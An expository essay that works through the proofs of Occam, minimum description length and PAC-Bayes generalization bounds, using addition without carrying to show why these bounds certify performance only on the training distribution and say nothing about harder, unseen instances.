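# Why Occam and PAC-Bayes generalization bounds do not license extrapolation to harder instances

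## Learning from easy problems and being tested on hard ones

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will keep working on further examples. Its central results are generalization bounds, theorems that use facts about a training run, such as the number of examples and how many the rule gets wrong, to put an upper limit on how often the rule will err afterwards. Several families of bounds favour simple rules. Occam and minimum description length bounds are tighter for rules that take few bits to write down. Similarly, PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are tighter for rules that one weighted heavily before seeing any data.

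All of these bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) compare this to a student whose tests contain only the types of problem covered in class. In an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson credited the theory of the 1980s with explaining generalization within one distribution, but saw no theorems that establish much about an AI model's behaviour on prompts unlike any in its training. Yet people often want a model to handle such prompts, which pose harder problems than the ones they could train it on.

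### Why anyone would train only on easy problems

Ordinary supervised training needs labels, which are correct answers that someone attaches to the training problems. Labels for easy problems are cheap and reliable. The AI company Anthropic explains in a list of open research directions that labels for hard problems are noisier where experts disagree, cost more because only specialists or experiments can provide them, and may contain systematic mistakes. The systematic mistakes are the worst of the three because a capable model can learn to reproduce them and will earn a better training score by doing so.

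Labels on hard problems can be unreliable even when the questions have objective answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite a finding that people who hold or are studying for doctorates err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many fields, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final internal review. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because nobody available could settle them. The defects they looked for ranged from wrong answers to faulty notation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong labels. But an ambiguous question with one official answer is also a poor training example.

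For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed part of the same exam and kept 116 of 202 text-only physics questions after removing the flawed ones. They checked only the questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, as wrong, so flaws may well remain among the others. In a second benchmark of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 and dropped one. Specialists wrote these test questions with some care, whereas training sets are far larger and nobody gives each item that much attention.

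Formal mathematics is a partial exception, since software can check a formal proof line by line. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that some of them came with certificates for the proof checker Lean, and that hardly any of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. Such a checker supplies trustworthy labels on problems far beyond most people, but it confirms only that the conclusion follows. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, stresses that this leaves open whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians were asking. For ten machine-checked results that OpenAI had published in August, the proofs ran to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to only 55.6 kilobytes. But the statements contained 218 definitions made up for the purpose, and four weeks later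 experts were still disputing whether one of the ten was formulated correctly. The case for training only on easy problems is therefore weaker in formal mathematics than elsewhere, and strongest where no checker exists and expert judgement itself goes wrong.

The remedy is to train on easy problems with good labels and hope that the result carries over to hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles rated below a difficulty cutoff and tested them on puzzles rated above it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) used competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, with answers and worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The paper compares this setup for the harder levels to work on the great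 unsolved problems of mathematics, where no answers are available either.

In experiments like these, the researchers have the answers to the hard problems, but they keep them out of the training data and use them only to score the test. In the situation that motivates the experiments, nobody has the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point about using AI agents for safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which people can score, and hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, which people judge badly. But if nobody can score the second task, nobody can directly measure whether the skill has transferred. Bowkis and colleagues propose either finding better ways to score the hard task or understanding generalization well enough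 to predict the transfer without scoring it. A theorem that predicted performance on hard problems from performance on easy ones would be a very good example of the second approach, which is why it is tempting to use the existing bounds for this purpose.

### Addition without carrying

Everyone knows the right answers to addition problems, so it is easy to see what a learner has and has not learned. Each *instance*, or individual problem, is a pair of five-digit numbers to add, with leading zeros where necessary. An instance is easy if no column of digits sums to ten or more, and hard otherwise. For example, 00023 + 00045 is easy, but 00027 + 00035 is hard because 7 + 5 = 12.

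A *rule*, or hypothesis in the literature, is a function that gives an answer to every instance, easy or hard. For example, a trained system will return an answer to 27 + 35 even if its training contained no problem like it. The *true rule*, written $f$, gives the correct answer to every instance. In this task, $f$ is ordinary addition.

The *easy distribution*, $D_{\text{easy}}$, is the probability distribution that supplies the labelled training instances. In this example, it fills each of the five columns with a pair of digits chosen at random from the 55 pairs, out of 100, that sum to nine or less. The *hard distribution*, $D_{\text{hard}}$, supplies the harder instances on which people will use the rule. Here it chooses at random among all five-digit pairs in which at least one column reaches ten. Only $0.55^5$ of all five-digit pairs, about 5%, are easy. The *support* of a distribution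 is the set of instances it can produce. The two supports in this example have no instances in common. The pair 00027 and 00035, for instance, is in the support of the hard distribution but not the easy one.

The *error* of a rule $h$ is the probability that it answers wrongly on an instance from a named distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq f(x)\,].$$

A rule's error rate depends on the distribution of problems it is tested on. For example, a rule might add correctly except that it misreads a 9 in the last column as an 8. Only two of the 55 digit pairs that the easy distribution allows contain a 9 (9 with 0, and 0 with 9), so the rule's error on that distribution is 2/55, or 3.6%. Nines are much more common in the hard distribution, where the same rule errs about 20% of the time.

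The *training error* is the fraction of the training sample that the rule gets wrong. Anyone with the sample can compute it, but they can't compute the error, which is what we want to know. The two can differ by chance. With 20 training problems, there is a $(53/55)^{20}$, or about 48%, chance that none contains a last-column 9, in which case the rule that misreads nines has a training error of zero. With 200 problems, that chance is below one in a thousand.

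Multiplying 53/55 by itself in this way is valid only if the training problems are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every problem comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another, as when you draw slips from an urn and put each one back. Problems on a worksheet are not independent if each repeats the previous one with a single digit changed. A course that starts with carry-free sums and moves on to carrying does not use the same distribution throughout. Neither does training on the easy distribution and then using the rule on the hard one, however carefully the training sample was drawn.

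Ordinary addition and *columnwise* addition agree on every easy instance. Columnwise addition adds each column separately, writes down the last digit of each sum and drops the carry. Easy instances have no carries, so both rules give the same answer, such as 68 for 00023 + 00045. They differ only where a column's sum reaches ten. Many other rules also agree with ordinary addition on the easy instances. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, states the general fact that training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, and that infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ elsewhere.

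### What "harder" can mean

These definitions don't refer to difficulty. "Easy" and "hard" name two distributions, and a proof about them would still hold if the names were swapped. This may be an advantage, because difficulty is hard to measure. Hase and colleagues use seven measures, including school grade, expert rating, question length and number of reasoning steps. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard questions are for such models. The human measures mostly correlated poorly with these estimates. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on a set of school word problems and −0.08 on competition mathematics. The paper also found that training at one level of difficulty often helps little at others.

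Whether a generalization bound for easy problems also applies to hard ones depends on how the hard distribution relates to the easy one, and there are three distinct cases.

A problem may be harder because it is longer. Suppose a model is trained to add numbers of up to five digits and then tested on fifty-digit numbers. No fifty-digit problem is in the support of the training distribution. But if the problem has no carries, each column is one of the 55 ordered digit pairs that sum to at most 9, all seen in training, and only the number of columns is new.

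A problem may also have a feature that never occurred in training, as a carry does in the set-up above, whether the numbers have five digits or fifty. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then shown a photograph where that pixel is yellow. The training data are equally consistent with a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow, though nobody seriously expects the network to fail. The yellow pixel, like the carry, is absent from the training data, even though it doesn't make the picture difficult in any everyday sense.

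The harder problems may instead have occurred in training, but rarely. If the training distribution is changed so that one problem in a thousand contains a carry, it is still the easy distribution as defined above, because it supplies the training instances. A sample of 1,000 problems then has about a 37% chance of containing no carry, while a sample of 10,000 will practically always contain some. The important quantity is the *weight ratio*, which is how much rarer, at worst, a set of instances can be in training than in use. If every problem in use has a carry, and the various carry problems keep their relative frequencies, the ratio here is one to a thousand. If carries never occur in training, the ratio is zero, and Aaronson and colleagues think that most cases people care about in practice may be like this.

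Real changes in difficulty mix these cases, and a difficulty score does not show the mix. A highly rated chess puzzle may require a longer sequence of moves than any puzzle in training. It may also require recognizing a pattern that low-rated puzzles rarely or never contain. If a learner has seen only short sums without carries, a fifty-digit sum with many carries is harder both because it is longer and because it requires carrying.

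Suppose training on easy problems has gone as well as it could. The sample was large and i.i.d., every label was correct, and the trained rule fits all of them and has a short description. A bound then gives a *certificate*, an upper limit on that rule's error. For example, it might guarantee that, unless the sample was unlucky, the rule errs on at most 1% of instances from the easy distribution. What does this imply about its error on the hard distribution?

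## How the Occam bound is proved and what the short description does in it

The simplest certificate of this kind is the Occam bound. It applies to a rule that answers every training instance correctly, and it limits the rule's error on the easy distribution based on the sample size and the length of the rule's description. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth popularized the idea in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*, named after the maxim that one should not assume more than one needs. The proof requires only elementary probability.

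### From one bad rule to every rule at once

Start with a single rule, chosen before anyone draws the sample, and suppose that its error on the easy distribution is above some number $e$. Then it answers each training instance correctly with probability below $1-e$. The instances are independent, so the probability that it answers all $m$ of them correctly is below

$$(1-e)^m \le \exp(-em).$$

The inequality holds because $1-e$ is never larger than $\exp(-e)$. For example, a rule with an error of 1% has about a one in 23,000 chance of fitting all of 1,000 training examples.

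That is enough only if the learner has a single rule to consider, and in practice it picks from many rules after seeing the sample. If there are a million rules with an error of 1%, then on average about 43 of them will fit all 1,000 examples by luck, and the learner may pick one of those. So the proof has to cover every rule the learner might pick, and the chances that each bad rule fits the sample by luck have to add up to a small total.

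A fixed code describes each rule by its own string of zeros and ones, called its codeword, and $L(h)$ is the number of bits in the codeword of the rule $h$. The code must be a *prefix code*, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, but a code containing both 0 and 01 is not one.

Now toss a fair coin over and over, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The resulting sequence begins with a particular codeword of $L$ bits with probability $2^{-L}$. It cannot begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events exclude each other, so their probabilities sum to at most 1:

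$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality. For the four codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Without the prefix condition, the sum could be infinite, because there are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, and using all of them as codewords would add 1 to the sum for every length.

Next, choose a small number $d$, the probability of failure that one is willing to accept overall, and give each rule the share $d \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$ of it. Failure for the rule $h$ means that it fits the whole sample although its error is above its certificate $e$. The chance of this is at most $\exp(-em)$, so choose the certificate that makes this equal to the rule's share:

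$$\exp(-em) = d \cdot 2^{-L(h)}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad e = \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{m}.$$

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). By Kraft's inequality, the shares sum to at most $d$. So with probability at least $1-d$ over the draw of the sample, every rule with no training errors satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{m}.$$

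Since this holds for all such rules at once, the learner can search in any way, and the certificate covers whichever rule it returns. The proof doesn't assume that the true rule is short. If only very long rules fit the sample, the bound is still correct, but the certificates are useless.

### What the certificates look like

Suppose the sample is 10,000 carry-free addition problems and the failure probability is 1%. In some code, columnwise addition takes 60 bits, and ordinary addition takes 90 because it also has to handle the carry. (These lengths are made up, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values.) Both rules fit the whole sample. The bound on the error rate is $(60 \times 0.693 + 4.6)/10{,}000$, or 0.46%, for columnwise addition and 0.67% for ordinary addition. Each additional bit raises the bound by about 0.007 percentage points.

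Both rules have zero error on the easy distribution. A lower certificate is a smaller upper bound on a rule's error, so it does not mean that the rule errs less.

At the other extreme is a lookup table that lists the 10,000 training problems and their answers. There are about 503 million carry-free pairs of five-digit numbers, so each problem takes about 29 bits to write down without its answer. The table is therefore at least 289,000 bits long, and its certificate is about 2,000%. For a sample of this size, the bound becomes vacuous at roughly 14,400 bits, so it guards against memorization in the sense that it guarantees nothing for a description as long as this table.

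The 99% applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, warns against reading such a guarantee as the probability that the particular rule learned is good. Afterwards, one can say that either the certificate is true or the sample was one of the unlucky ones, which come up at most 1% of the time. Trusting the rule on that basis takes a further step of reasoning.

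Practitioners usually also test a trained rule on fresh examples. Suppose the rule answers 10,000 fresh carry-free problems correctly. Because the rule was fixed before these problems were drawn, the calculation for a single rule is enough, and the certificate is $\ln(100)/10{,}000$, or 0.046%, however long the rule's description is. The Occam bound is ten times weaker because it uses the same examples to choose the rule and to certify it, and so has to include a term for the description's length.

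### Where the easy distribution enters the proof

Kraft's inequality concerns only strings, and the union bound holds for any events, so neither depends on the easy distribution. The proof uses that distribution twice in the calculation for a single rule. First, a rule with error above $e$ answers a training instance correctly with probability below $1-e$ only because the error is measured on the distribution the instance was drawn from. Second, multiplying these probabilities requires the instances to be independent. The failure probability $d$ is therefore also a probability over samples from the easy distribution.

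Proving the same bound for the hard distribution would require showing that a rule with a large error on hard instances is unlikely to fit $m$ easy ones. But columnwise addition gets every hard instance wrong and fits $m$ easy ones with probability 1. The rest of the proof would not give a useful bound, because it needs this probability to be small for every rule with a large error on hard instances.

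Sterkenburg compares the i.i.d. assumption to what philosophers call the uniformity of nature, the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He says a change of distribution between learning and use threatens the whole framework, because the "true" error no longer has a stable meaning. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, add that it is often hard to tell what remains of the theory's results when one relaxes the assumption.

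### Rules that make some training errors

Real training often leaves a few errors. The bound can allow for these if one replaces the calculation for a single rule by Hoeffding's inequality. For a rule chosen in advance, the probability that its training error falls short of its true error by more than $t$ is at most $\exp(-2mt^2)$. Setting this equal to $d \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$ and solving for $t$ gives a bound that holds, with probability at least $1-d$, for every rule at once:

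$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2m}}.$$

With the numbers above, the square root is 4.8 percentage points for a 60-bit rule and 5.8 for a 90-bit rule. So a 60-bit rule that gets 100 of the 10,000 training problems wrong has a certificate of 5.8%. For a rule without training errors, this version gives a bound about ten times larger than the first. It also improves more slowly with more examples, because halving the square root takes four times as many instead of about twice as many. It depends on the easy distribution in the same way, since Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the error on a distribution and the error on a sample from that distribution.

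### Minimum description length

The Hoeffding version suggests a method of learning: accept a longer rule only if it removes enough training errors to pay for its length. The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, arrives at a similar trade-off by way of data compression. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the training questions, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels with a two-part code. The first part describes a rule, and the second part contains whatever the receiver needs in order to recover the labels from the rule's answers. The principle recommends the rule that makes the total shortest:

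$$L(h) + L(\text{labels given } h).$$

For 10,000 carry-free problems, sending each five-digit answer separately takes about 166,000 bits. Sending the rule for ordinary addition takes 90 bits, and the second part of the code is practically empty because the rule makes no mistakes. The rule that misreads a 9 in the last column as an 8 would get about 364 of the answers wrong. Identifying those answers would take roughly 2,250 bits, and correcting them would take another 6,000. Ordinary addition would therefore give a shorter two-part code than the misreading rule even if its description were several thousand bits longer. When several rules fit the labels perfectly, the shortest rule gives the shortest two-part code and also has the lowest Occam certificate.

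The best-known theorems about this method concern *consistency*, meaning whether it reaches the right answer as the sample grows without limit. In 1991, Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved that if the data are i.i.d. draws from one distribution, and that distribution has a finite description in the code, then with probability 1 the two-part code selects exactly that distribution for all sufficiently large samples.

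The search here is for the source of the data. Ordinary and columnwise addition agree on every easy instance, so they describe that source equally well. More carry-free data will never distinguish them, and the 60-bit rule will still give the shorter two-part code.

Consistency can be a very weak property. Sterkenburg discusses a textbook example of a learner that stores its training examples and answers 0 to everything it has not seen. This learner is consistent if the possible instances can be listed one after another. In the addition task, it would eventually store nearly all of the 503 million easy problems, and its error on the easy distribution would approach zero, but it would still answer 0 to every problem with a carry.

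### What Blumer and colleagues proved

The 1987 paper was about computation as much as statistics. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits a sample is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a great range of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Blumer and colleagues therefore asked for less than the shortest rule. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain, an *Occam algorithm* is one that runs in a reasonable time and, for a sample of $m$ instances labelled by a true rule of $\ell$ bits, returns a rule that fits the sample and has at most

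$$\ell^{\,c}\, m^{\alpha}$$

bits, where $c$ is at least 1 and $\alpha$ is at least 0 but below 1.

The allowed length may grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. If the true rule has 90 bits, $c$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is one half, the algorithm may return a rule of 9,000 bits for 10,000 examples, which gives a poor error bound of 62%. With a million examples, the limit rises to 90,000 bits, but the error bound falls to 6.2%. So a fairly crude preference for short rules is enough for learning, given plenty of data from the same source.

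### Whether the shortness does any work

Blumer and colleagues presented their theorem as support for Occam's razor, and many textbooks have followed them. But the length of a description does only one thing in the proof, which is to set the rule's share of the failure probability. Any other way of sharing it out would do. If each rule has a weight $w(h)$ and the weights sum to at most 1, the same steps give

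$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) \le \frac{\ln(1/w(h)) + \ln(1/d)}{m}$$

for every rule with no training errors. A code of length $L$ is the special case $w = 2^{-L}$. The weights need not express anybody's beliefs about which rule is true.

We can also choose the code freely. In most programming languages ordinary addition is a single symbol, while columnwise addition takes a loop and an instruction to drop the carry. The order of the two certificates could easily reverse in such a language, although neither rule would have changed. Sterkenburg quotes a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which concludes that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

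The proof does require fixing the weights before seeing the sample. Otherwise one could look at the sample first, give a weight of 1 to the lookup table of its 10,000 answers, and claim a certificate of 0.046% for that table. The union bound would not apply, because a different sample would have led to a different table with a weight of 1, and the weights of all these tables would add up to far more than 1.

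Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, shows that very long rules can get good certificates too. We can number all possible rules for a yes-or-no problem in some order and consider only those whose number is $p^{p^p}$ for a prime $p$ no larger than the sample size. For 10,000 examples there are 1,229 such primes. If one of these rules fits the sample, equal weights give it a certificate of 0.12%, much better than that of the 60-bit rule. Most of these rules are extremely long. For the largest prime, even the *number of bits* in the description has nearly 40,000 digits. Shalizi concludes that short rules get good certificates because there are few of them, and that any equally small set, chosen in advance, would do as well.

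An experiment in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the number of candidates matters. It used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, with 100 inputs for training and the other 28 for testing. It measured a function's complexity by how well a standard method compresses the function's list of outputs. One learner picked at random among the functions that fit the training labels and had complexity below a chosen limit. When the limit was below the true function's complexity, the learner usually could not fit the training labels. When the limit was above the true function's complexity, the error grew roughly in proportion to the limit, as the bound would suggest, because each additional bit doubles the number of candidates.

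But a restriction unrelated to simplicity can also shrink the set. Mingard and colleagues give the example of allowing only functions with exactly 32 ones among their 128 outputs. This cuts the number of candidates by a factor of more than 100 million, or about 28 bits in the bound. Some of the remaining functions are very regular, such as 32 ones followed by 96 zeros, but others have their ones scattered at random.

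### Herrmann's objection and the reply

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, used this freedom to argue against the usual reading of the theorem. He proved a very similar theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex rules. If the original theorem justifies a preference for simple rules, he argued, then his justifies a preference for complex ones, so neither theorem can justify either preference. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarize it, the Anti-Occam algorithm considers as many rules as an Occam algorithm would, but complex ones instead of simple ones. Since the proof depends only on the number of rules, the required sample is the same size.

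These complex rules might all fail to fit the sample, so Herrmann assumes that the rules are similar enough for at least one to agree with the true rule on the training examples. He argues that Occam algorithms also tacitly need such an assumption, because nobody knows beforehand whether the true rule is among the short ones.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Occam algorithms don't need it. The permitted length $\ell^{\,c} m^{\alpha}$ is never below $\ell$, so the true rule is always among the candidates. If $\ell$ is unknown, one can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until something fits. One can't start with the most complex rules in the same way, because a rule can have arbitrarily long descriptions, so there may be no most complex one. One could keep only the shortest description of each rule, but finding it can be NP-hard. Admitting every rule above a certain length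 would require a sample that grows exponentially with $n$, because there are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits and almost all of them are complex.

This reply succeeds as a defence of Occam algorithms. Any rule on Shalizi's list of 1,229 enormous programs would have an excellent certificate if it fit the data, but without special knowledge there is no reason to expect that one will. Ordering rules by length gives a learner a place to start and a way to continue. Shalizi sympathizes with much of the reply but thinks it unfair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined for depending on the choice of code, since Occam algorithms also depend on it.

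The two sides hardly disagree on the philosophical question. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that the theorem gives no reason to think a simpler rule is more likely to be correct. They regard length as a convenient way to organize the search, and say that another quantity with a natural lowest value could in principle replace it. They also suggest that the passages about Occam's razor in the 1987 paper were "decorative prose", meant to give a technical result wider interest. Mingard and colleagues, including Louis, had already written that the paper "turns out not to really be about Occam's razor at all", because it gives no grounds for preferring the simple rule when a set of complex rules fits the data equally well.

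Judea Pearl, on whose work Blumer and colleagues built, made much the same point in 1978. He explained that simplicity was only incidental to his analysis, and that an arbitrary set with the same number of rules would have given identical results. Sterkenburg (2024) quotes the passage in an earlier paper with the same main title.

The proof uses the length of a rule's description only to limit how many rules could have fitted the easy sample by luck. It does not treat a short description as evidence that the rule gives correct answers on harder instances that never occur in training. Columnwise addition, for example, did not fit the easy sample by luck, so this argument does not rule it out.

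### A qualified defence of simplicity

Sterkenburg thinks that learning theory does support a preference for simplicity, provided that simplicity is measured for a whole class of rules. His measure is the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. For yes-or-no problems, it is the size of the largest set of instances that the class can label in every possible way. A class with a low VC dimension cannot fit every labelling of a large sample, so a good fit is informative. Unlike description length, this measure doesn't depend on the language used to write down the rules. It can also conflict with intuitions about simplicity. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable number, but their VC dimension is infinite because they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

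A central theorem of the field is that training error is a reliable guide to true error for all rules in a class at once, whatever the distribution, exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples are needed. Sterkenburg argued in 2024 that anyone who wants this guarantee has to choose a class that is simple in this sense. But the guarantee is only that the chosen rule will be nearly as good as the best one in the class, which may itself be bad. Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, and leaves that choice to what people already know about the problem.

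His 2026 paper extends the argument to learners that start with a large class, divide it into a sequence of smaller ones, and penalize rules from the more complex ones. His example has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the bound on how far the learner can fall short of it is about half what it would be without the penalty. If the best rule appears only in the last class, the bound is about 2% larger. A preference for simplicity can therefore be worthwhile even if one doesn't believe that the truth is simple.

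The learner also gets evidence about which case it is in. Low training error in a simple class is a good sign, while high training error, or a hypothesis chosen from far along the sequence of classes, is a reason to reconsider the classes. This is a sound reason to penalize complexity when the examples come from the distribution that matters, and Sterkenburg restricts the argument to a stable distribution. If the training data had no carries, a learner that had put columnwise addition in the simplest class would never see either warning sign.

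## How PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to trained neural networks

The Occam bound needs a list of rules, each with its own codeword, but the rules a neural network can represent don't come as a list. A network's answers depend on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. These can vary continuously, so no prior can give a positive share to every possible setting. Rounding the weights solves this in principle, but the descriptions become very long. A fairly small network with a million weights, at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits to describe, and its certificate would be vacuous for any sample of fewer than about 5.5 million examples.

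PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the first problem, and often reduce the second, by certifying a distribution over rules instead of a single rule. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson began this line of work in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) presents them as a generalization of the union bound that still works when there are infinitely many rules.

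### Priors, posteriors and the divergence between them

The *prior*, $P$, is a probability distribution over rules that one fixes before seeing the sample. The weights $2^{-L(h)}$ from a prefix code are one example, if they sum to 1. The *posterior*, $Q$, is a distribution over rules that the learner chooses after seeing the sample. To answer an instance, one draws a rule from $Q$ and gives that rule's answer. The error of $Q$ is therefore the average error of the rules drawn from it:

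$$\mathrm{err}_D(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\,[\,\mathrm{err}_D(h)\,].$$

Its training error is likewise the average of their training errors.

The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' rule determines the posterior by multiplying each rule's prior probability by the probability that the rule gave to the data, then rescaling. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the PAC-Bayes theorem lets the learner arrive at $Q$ in any way, not only by Bayes' rule. For example, $Q$ could be the network weights from ordinary training plus random noise. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs either, just as the weights in the Occam bound did not.

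In place of the description length, the theorem has the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of the posterior from the prior. For a list of rules, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)},$$

and for continuous weights an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if $Q$ and $P$ are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ gives a positive probability to something that $P$ rules out.

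Suppose a rule adds each column separately and uses a table to find which digit to write when a column's sum is ten or more. The table needs an entry for each sum from 10 to 18, and each entry can be any of ten digits, so there are a billion possible tables. Specifying one takes about 30 bits. If the rest of the rule takes 60 bits, a posterior concentrated on a single table has a divergence of $90 \ln 2$, or about 62. A posterior spread evenly over all billion tables has a divergence of $60 \ln 2$, or about 42. Its training error is still zero, because carry-free problems never use the table.

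So a posterior can lower its divergence from the prior by leaving unspecified whatever does not affect the training error. For a network, that may be the exact values of many weights. For a learner trained on sums without carries, it includes how to handle a column that adds up to ten or more.

### The theorem and its proof

Choose a number $\lambda > 0$ before drawing the sample. Then, with probability at least $1-d$ over a sample of $m$ instances from the easy distribution, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

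$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q) \le \text{training error of } Q + \frac{\lambda}{8m} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/d)}{\lambda}.$$

This form of the bound is due to Olivier Catoni, and the proof here follows Alquier. For a rule $h$, $\mathrm{gap}(h)$ is its error on the easy distribution minus its training error. We want to bound the average gap under $Q$.

The difficulty is that $Q$ depends on the sample, while $P$ does not. *Change of measure* is an inequality that replaces an average under $Q$ by an average under $P$. For any function $g$ of the rules,

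$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, e^{g(h)} \;\ge\; \ln \sum_h Q(h)\,\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}\,e^{g(h)} \;\ge\; \sum_h Q(h)\left[g(h) - \ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\,g(h) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The first inequality holds because the sum includes only rules to which $Q$ gives a positive probability. The second holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Setting $g(h) = \lambda\,\mathrm{gap}(h)$ and rearranging gives

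$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\,\mathrm{gap}(h) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln W, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\,e^{\lambda\,\mathrm{gap}(h)}.$$

$W$ depends on the sample but not on $Q$, so if $W$ is small for a given sample, the inequality limits the gap for every posterior at once. The union bound served this purpose in the Occam proof.

The next step is *concentration*, and it is where the easy distribution comes in. For a rule fixed in advance, the training error is an average of $m$ independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, whose expected value is the rule's error on the easy distribution. An exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality then says that, averaged over all samples $S$,

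$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{\lambda\,\mathrm{gap}(h)} \le e^{\lambda^2/(8m)}.$$

This holds for each rule, so it also holds on average over rules drawn from $P$. Because $P$ does not depend on the sample, we can swap the two averages, which gives $\mathbb{E}_S\,W \le e^{\lambda^2/(8m)}$.

Finally, *Markov's inequality* says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds $1/d$ times its average with probability at most $d$. So with probability at least $1-d$,

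$$\ln W \le \frac{\lambda^2}{8m} + \ln(1/d).$$

Substituting this into the inequality for the gap and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the theorem.

The best value of $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{8m\,(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/d))}$, but nobody knows the divergence until training is over. McAllester's form of the bound does without $\lambda$. In a version that Andreas Maurer later sharpened, it reads

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q) \le \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/d)}{2m}}.$$

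The price is small. With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.9.

The Occam bound for rules with training errors is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one rule $h$, the divergence reduces to $\ln(1/P(h))$, which equals $L(h)\ln 2$ when $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$. For 10,000 carry-free problems, the best $\lambda$ for a 60-bit rule is about 1,922, and Catoni's form then gives columnwise addition a penalty of 4.8 percentage points, the same as in the Hoeffding version. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty for ordinary addition at 90 bits is 5.9 points, compared with 5.8 for the best $\lambda$ at that length, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ raises the penalty only slightly.

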